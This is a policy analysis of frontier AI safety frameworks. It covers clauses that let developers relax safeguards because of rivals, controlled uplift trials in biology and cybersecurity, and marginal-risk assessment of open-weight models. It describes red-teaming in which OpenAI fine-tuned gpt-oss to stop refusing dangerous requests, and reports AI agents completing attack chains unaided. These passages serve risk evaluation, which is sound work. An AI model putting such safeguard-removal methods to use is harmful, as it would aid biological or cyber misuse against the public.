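OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under section 4.3 by early December 2026. The most obvious opportunity was Astra, the first model it rated Critical, but OpenAI added safeguards and restricted access instead.

Anthropic fears a situation in which one developer pauses while others press on, but its policy says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) with eight claims on matters such as the models' covert abilities, the harm to expect from known faults and the company's monitoring. None of the eight claims is that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

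The promises about competitors may soon matter more. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research. The company based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

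Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so the filing means the promise is close to applying. For the promise to apply, Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it warns in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The largest change a developer has made because of its rivals did not involve any of these clauses. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February to prepare for competitors who might not follow it, and no condition about public acknowledgement or relative protection applies to a rewrite. Counting how often companies have used their clauses is therefore not enough to judge how far competition has weakened safety frameworks.

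### The race to the bottom

One objection to these clauses is that they let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. If OpenAI can relax its safeguards because a rival has, other companies can relax theirs because OpenAI has. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, and says this is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety."

That promise only partly prevents safeguards from weakening. Suppose that three equally capable models block 90%, 80% and 20% of dangerous requests, and that all three developers have adopted OpenAI's clause. The developer at 20% cannot use the clause, because no rival is less protective, so the lowest level does not fall. But the clause lets the other two weaken their safeguards until they block just over 20%. If both did, the average would fall from 63% to about 21%.

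The condition about overall risk should prevent most of that fall. Imagine an attacker who tries two equally capable models, OpenAI's and a rival's, and suppose that a refusal by one makes a refusal by the other no more likely. The attacker fails only if both refuse:

chance of getting help = 1 − (share blocked by OpenAI × share blocked by the rival)

| Rival blocks | OpenAI blocks | Attacker gets help |
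|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 20% | 21% | 96% |
| 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% |

If the rival blocks 20% of requests and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to block 21%, the attacker's chance of success rises by 14 percentage points, which is a meaningful increase. If the rival blocks nothing, relaxing makes no difference to this attacker, so the condition permits almost any reduction. The condition therefore gives the least protection when a rival has been most reckless. A rival that releases its model's weights comes close to blocking nothing, because users can remove the safeguards.

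OpenAI can relax its safeguards without adding risk only while attackers can get the same help from a rival's model and know how to use that model. If the rival later withdraws its model or improves its safeguards, OpenAI's model becomes the easier one to misuse. Section 4.3 does not require OpenAI to restore its original safeguards when that happens. Such a requirement would be a small burden on the company and would end the relaxation once the reason for it was gone.

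The conditions also require OpenAI to know enough about a rival's safeguards to confirm that they are worse and show that its own are better, but companies keep many details of their safeguards secret so that attackers cannot study them. The word "rigorously" should stop OpenAI from acting on a rumour, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is rigorous and whether an increase in risk is meaningful.

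Anthropic's version leaves more room for a race, because it sets no minimum relative to the rival. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises a related concern, that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. GovAI still concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it doesn't answer the objection, because competitors can still plan around a company's honest statement that it will not pause alone.

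Competition does not always have this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he leads, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The policy's argument about careful developers losing influence is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks than for an indefinite pause. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to drop a precaution should therefore have to show that it would lose its position by keeping that particular precaution.

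The European rule avoids the race more reliably than OpenAI's conditions, because an unsafe model can never become the baseline. But OpenAI could not simply adopt that rule, since section 4.3 covers cases where the rival's model is unsafe. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Every relevant developer would then have to meet the same standard, and a rival's weak safeguards would be a reason to act against the rival.

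## Experiments that measure uplift

In controlled trials from 2025, AI greatly improved novices' answers to written biology questions, but it did not significantly improve their chances of completing a series of laboratory tasks or an entire cyberattack. AI agents released in 2026 completed the same cyberattacks almost unaided.

### How an uplift trial works

A well-designed trial has five parts:

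- The researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, so that differences in skill and motivation are due only to chance.
- The control group gets the baseline resources, usually the internet.
- Everyone does a task that stands in for the real harm, such as producing a harmless virus or writing an attack plan.
- Graders apply a scoring rule that the researchers fixed in advance, ideally without knowing who had the model.
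- The researchers also decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

If a study doesn't assign AI access at random, the people who use AI may already be better at the task. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But teams had registered as either AI or human-only. Those able to set up an AI agent may already have been more skilled, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

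The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that companies describe the worrying level of uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and then rely on judgement. A company that chooses a numerical threshold after seeing the results can make the same trial look reassuring or alarming.

### The planning studies of 2024

The first well-known trials tested planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND, compared plans for a biological attack written by small teams. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Plans written with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbots kept their ordinary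 safeguards and refused some requests, so the study could have missed help that the models were capable of giving.

The study was also small. The researchers recruited 15 groups of three, and because the members of each group worked together, the study had at most 15 independent results rather than 45.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

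A trial with about 25 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect in most research on people. A forum post about OpenAI's study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, which presented an inconclusive result as a negative one. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither the RAND study nor OpenAI's should be considered conclusive.

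Meta ran two studies for its Llama 3 models the same year and reported no significant uplift in either. In one, pairs of people had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, with or without the model. In the other, 62 Meta employees attempted one hacking challenge with the internet and then a second with both the internet and Llama 3. Everyone in the hacking study used the model second, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of practice or tiredness.

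### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic used similar trials in 2025 to help decide how strictly to protect Claude Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's system card, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group.

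A high-scoring plan would not necessarily work. In an earlier trial, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made a real attempt fail.

Anthropic's policy still required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Anthropic could not determine this for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards. If the policy had required proof of uplift, the same small trial could have been a reason not to activate them.

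The research group Epoch AI considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified, but thought such tests showed only that AI-assisted attacks were plausible and were not strong evidence that an amateur could build a weapon.

By 2026, Anthropic was running trials with PhD-level biologists too. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors using Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison measures only the new model's improvement over the old one.

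### Written biology questions

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the controls had internet access but no AI.

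AI raised accuracy about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large effect. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they rise faster than accuracy does.

The groups were not entirely random. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 generally did one task under one condition. Novices with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the controls and 22.2% for experts who had the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

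The exception shows how much the control group's resources matter. In a long virology exercise, the controls scored 58.2% and the people with AI 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had given all participants the published paper that explained the method, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, since nobody had to find the paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

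### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help novices do physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

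The trial mainly measured whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. One group could use the internet, including YouTube. The other also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

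| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05. The last row meets that standard, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of many comparisons in the study.

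AI helped more with getting started than with finishing. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked and completed cell culture about six days sooner. This could matter in a longer trial, because people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually.

The result surprised people who study the subject. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A researcher who helped run the trial reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat (METR, 2026).

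### Why a non-significant result does not rule out uplift

Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the interval covers the true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, the two ends correspond to these rates with AI:

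6.6% × 0.24 = 1.6%

6.6% × 2.62 = 17.3%

The trial is therefore consistent with AI seriously hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their chances. A developer could use this result to conclude that the models were below a threshold of a fivefold increase, at least for these models and tasks, but not that they were below a threshold of a doubling.

The interval even includes the relative effect the forecasters expected, a 2.25-fold rise from 12% to 27%. But they greatly overestimated how many people in each group would finish.

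Those low success rates also made the interval wide. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would have detected 90% of the time. At the 6.6% success rate observed without AI, the trial's statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, was only 36% for a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. Detecting that effect reliably would take around 400 people per group.

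The researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it should carry less weight than the planned comparison, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, also describes a positive trend.

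### From written answers to laboratory work

The written and laboratory trials used many of the same models, so the models alone cannot explain why only one found a large effect. In a written trial, participants are given the problem in clear technical language and only have to answer it correctly. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand.

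Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for practical skill that people gain by doing rather than reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

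But the models' own mistakes were also part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on choosing the right fragments and method, a step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

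The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Good advice might not have raised the overall rate to 41%, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. Even so, correct advice from an AI could have helped considerably without teaching any manual skill.

The cell culture result also suggests that lack of experience is a weaker barrier than many experts assumed. More than half of the controls succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so it would be unwise to rely on inexperience for security.

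However, the trial left out some real obstacles. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, broke the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone who completed every task would still have been some way from carrying out such a project alone. Such a trial can therefore overstate how many people would succeed in reality and understate how much AI would help a more practised user.

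### Cyberattacks

The largest cybersecurity trial among these studies had a similar result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for Britain's AI Security Institute, assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps towards breaking into a practice system. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

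On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. AI's effect on completing whole attacks was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. When hardly anyone in either group succeeds, a trial cannot detect much uplift in completion, even if the model is very useful for the early steps.

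Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people enough skill or motivation to continue. Unlike in the laboratory trial, the models' safeguards sometimes hindered participants. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three more attempts, so the trial probably understates what the same models could do without safeguards.

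### Forming a control group without AI

A control group without AI is increasingly hard to form because search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and all known chatbots on the participants' devices and the laboratory's network. Even then, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions.

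Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which shows ordinary links without an AI summary. They also tracked the use of models on their own platform, but they could not rule out that participants had used AI elsewhere.

Secret use of AI makes the measured uplift smaller. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, and that a share *c* of the control group uses AI anyway and benefits just as much:

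measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

If 30% of the controls cheat, their success rate rises to 19%, and the measured uplift is 21 percentage points instead of 30.

Because uplift depends on the baseline, the published trials could have come out differently with other controls:

| Trial | What the controls could use | What might change with other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues; OpenAI, 2024 | The internet of the time | Today's AI search would probably reduce any advantage from these older models |
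| Anthropic, 2025 | Basic internet resources | Controls with an earlier Claude model would probably have made the uplift smaller |
| Zhang and colleagues | The internet without AI summaries | Controls with the key papers in hand might have done much better on some tasks |
| Hong and colleagues | The internet and YouTube, with AI blocked | A human teacher might have raised the controls' success rate; AI summaries might have narrowed the gap in early steps |
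| Aguirre and colleagues | No AI tools | Controls with an ordinary chatbot might have gained much of the "onboarding" uplift |

A trial could include two control groups, one with existing AI and one without. An extra group needs more participants, but METR's account suggests it need not cost much more, because most of the $1.9 million spent on the laboratory trial went on fixed costs.

### How quickly the results go out of date

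Developers released four new frontier models during the eight-week laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each release are reliable. This would work only if developers could strengthen the safeguards on models they had already released.

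The cyberattack trial went out of date fastest. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, including those that nearly all of the human participants had failed. The computing cost less than $20 in total.

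The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to restart stalled processes. The experiment did not test novices, some of whom might have struggled to install the software, and the targets had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack. But the earlier trial measured how much a chatbot helped a person who did the work, whereas an agent does most of the work itself, so that trial's finding of little uplift no longer describes what a novice can do with AI.

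Biology has changed less abruptly because software agents cannot handle cells themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes seen in the laboratory trial and handled poorly written questions much better. The researchers expect that new trials could find greater uplift. OpenAI now also tests its models on the messy data that laboratories produce. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use such data, although it tests agents rather than people working with agents.

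Anthropic has also become less confident. WDBO reports that the company said its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for today's models is no longer certain. Active Site, the organisation behind the laboratory trial, has planned a new study of novices for 2026, according to *Active Site*, a project description from the research training programme MATS. Until trials of current models are available, developers should not treat the 2025 results as an upper limit on how much AI can help a novice.

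### Trials and the net new criterion

An uplift trial can more easily disprove that an outcome is net new than prove it. Five people in the laboratory trial's control group completed the core tasks, which shows that a novice with a supplied laboratory can do so in eight weeks without AI. On a strict reading, completing those tasks would fail the net new criterion even if a future model enabled every novice to do it.

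Even if all 76 controls had failed, the outcome might still have been possible without AI. By a common statistical rule of thumb, when nobody in a group of *n* succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 76 people, that is about 4%, or 400 successes among 10,000 people willing to try. A developer that relies on a trial to show that novices "cannot" do something therefore has to decide how low a success rate counts as impossible.

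The cyberattack studies better support calling an outcome net new, but only if the description includes the actor and the cost, because skilled hackers could already carry out such attacks. Almost no novices in the trial completed the harder attacks, while an agent could complete them for a few dollars without expert guidance.

A trial is relevant to the criterion only if its control group works without advanced AI. Because trials produce success rates rather than the yes-or-no answer the criterion requires, they are more useful for setting capability thresholds than for deciding which risks a framework covers.

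Even a precise success rate does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans.

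## Marginal risk and open-weight models

The dispute over publishing model weights is largely about marginal risk, because fraud, hacking and dangerous information all existed before open-weight models did. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline, which can be the internet, closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) or the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Developers have to estimate the risk correctly before release, because a trial that finds worrying uplift after the weights are published comes too late.

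### How the term spread

In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language models in stages, from smallest to largest, because it feared that people would use them for disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in August 2022, gave more cause for concern because users easily bypassed its filters and pornography made with its offshoots soon spread online. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had offered to researchers, leaked, and two US senators wrote to Meta about the danger of misuse.

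*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the debate over open models became contentious partly because studies left out different parts of the analysis. One study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Neither fact is enough to determine how much the models add to the danger.

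Some of the same researchers had already proposed a remedy in a policy brief. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert meeting, the brief urged people to consider marginal risk relative to closed models or older technologies. In February 2024, the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how the government should treat open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub all recommended considering marginal risk.

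Companies that publish or host open-weight models have an interest in this test because it excludes risks that others have already created. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works to prevent pandemics, also told the NTIA that marginal risk was important.

### Six steps for assessing an open release

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies. They borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how much to worry about it. It has six steps:

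1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and the way they would go about it.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences.** Identify what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences.
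5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how people could strengthen their defences against the added risk.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

The steps on defences cover whether existing protections would stop an attack, which uplift trials usually leave out. A model may write much better fraudulent emails than a novice could, but it adds little risk if a filter catches the emails regardless of who wrote them.

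The researchers applied the method to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, who target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one bot had produced over 100,000 images |
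| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images and several real incidents |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Withdrawing the models is not feasible, but action against distribution is |
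| Main assumption | Defenders keep their advantage as models improve | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Conclusion in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Sexual images show that an old harm can have a high marginal risk. People had altered such images with Photoshop for years, so a strict novelty test might exclude the harm. But open-weight models made such images much easier to produce without technical skill, and users could adapt a model to produce images of one particular person. Openness itself also added to the risk, because users can remove an open model's filters and run it on a laptop or even a phone, while the developer of a closed image generator can enforce its filters.

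For software flaws, openness seemed to matter less. Kapoor and colleagues gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open-weight model, and both found the problem. Monitoring ChatGPT's users might not have helped much either, because a request to find flaws looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a programmer who wants to fix them.

This second conclusion is now out of date. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders' better access to their own systems does not help here, because they have already found and fixed the flaw, and the attacker only has to act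 before the update arrives. The 2024 analysis did at least state the assumption that has since failed, which is the purpose of the sixth step.

#### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven studies of misuse against the six steps.

| Subject of the study | Steps covered fully | Partly | Not at all | Evidence of marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
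| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | 2 | 4 | 0 | Partial |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 1 | 3 | 2 | Partial |
| Child sexual abuse material | 6 | 0 | 0 | Full |

Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. It measured how common computer-generated material was on the relevant forums, traced most of it to versions of Stable Diffusion, and examined the weaknesses of possible defences. The disinformation study showed that AI made propaganda cheaper to write but did not count the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger.

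A low score does not mean that the risk is low. According to Kapoor and colleagues, an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not by itself demonstrate increased risk. Whether this lack of evidence is reassuring depends on who bears the burden of proof. Missing evidence favours release if critics must demonstrate marginal risk before a developer holds back, but it favours delay if the developer must rule the risk out, as Meta now tries to do. The six steps do not settle who bears that burden, though this question probably matters more than any of them.

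The paper acknowledges other limits. Its method provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot be used to decide whether to release a model. The method also covers only known kinds of misuse.

### The NTIA's definition

The NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It defined marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies, and it defined marginal benefits in the same way. To count as marginal, a risk had to meet three conditions:

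- It is greater for advanced models with public weights than for similar models without them.
- It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models and for technologies such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

Because a risk must meet all three conditions, the definition excludes many risks, including any danger that a closed model poses equally. This suits the question the NTIA had to answer, which was whether to regulate open-weight models differently from closed ones. It would be a poor test of whether a model is safe, and the NTIA warned against reading it as one, since the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

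Open and closed models must also be compared by risk rather than capability. Suppose an open model and a closed model are equally capable of helping an attacker, but the closed model's safeguards stop 90 out of every 100 attackers. The closed model then helps 10 of them, while the open model helps all 100. Capability tests run without safeguards would give both models the same score.

The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government not restrict them "at this time" and instead build its ability to act. Officials would collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could then restrict access to weights or take other measures, such as controlling the physical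 materials needed for a weapon.

The most useful idea in the NTIA's recommendations is the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching it. During this period, closed models give early warning, and the government can still keep the capability from becoming freely available. The NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a release was dangerous might come only afterward.

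### American policy since 2024

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's report in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. The government became more concerned about advanced models in 2026. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

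The administration then left American open-weight models out of the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the plan in August. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua, the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and companies submit them voluntarily. Open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities improve sharply.

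The case for reviewing the best open-weight models before release is stronger than the case for exempting them, because a review is most useful when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The exemption makes some sense if open-weight models are less capable than closed ones, since the government will already have tested a more capable model. But it will have tested that model as a closed product, which the developer can still fix or withdraw.

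US policymakers have meanwhile turned their attention to where the models come from. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the risks are growing as the models improve. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes US policy in October as a mixture of technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors, with no general ban.

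If people can download a capable Chinese model anyway, releasing an American one may add little danger and could draw users away from the Chinese one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore calls for the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The argument works for ordinary businesses, which may well prefer a safer model, but not for attackers, who will choose whichever model helps them most.

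### OpenAI's gpt-oss decision

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had tested the larger one more thoroughly than was usual for an open release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are of little use for judging a model that users can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

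According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's two main questions were whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The first answer depends on how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, while the second depends on other companies' releases.

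#### Making the model dangerous

The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do:

- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability hardly changed.
- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert mistakes into laboratory instructions, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
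- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with a command line and a browser.

The biology training worked well, partly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the browser. The cybersecurity training did little. Without hints, the model solved none of the exercises that simulated a whole network, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early.

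OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The biology results look different depending on the comparison.

| Compared with | Retrained gpt-oss in biology |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Below it |
| o3, which OpenAI had rated below High | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on three; about equal on outside tests |
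| Other open-weight models, as released | Generally the most capable, but often by little; clearly better on one test |
| Other open-weight models, retrained in the same way | Not tested |

#### What the comparison settled

The comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models supported its release, but OpenAI's framework did not depend on that comparison. The High threshold in biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so gpt-oss would have been below that threshold even if no other open-weight model had existed.

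The comparison would have been decisive if gpt-oss had reached High and a rival's model had matched it. The framework requires strong safeguards for a High model, and Wallace and colleagues had just shown that an attacker could train gpt-oss to stop refusing. In that case, OpenAI could have justified the release only by arguing that the danger was already public, probably under its clause on rivals' models.

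The margin was also fairly thin. OpenAI was already treating its newest system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, the level at which the framework requires safeguards. That closed product had come out a few weeks before the open-weight model, which was about as capable as o3.

Wallace and colleagues point out that they underestimated what an attacker could get from the other open-weight models, because they tested those models largely as they were but gave gpt-oss extra training and better tools. This is the safer kind of error, since it makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was. However, they could also have underestimated the risk of gpt-oss itself, because an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of it than OpenAI did.

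The researchers conclude that gpt-oss may add some "net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI still released it, so a novel capability does not prevent a release if it is small enough. This is consistent with the framework, in which OpenAI uses "net new" only to decide which risks to track.

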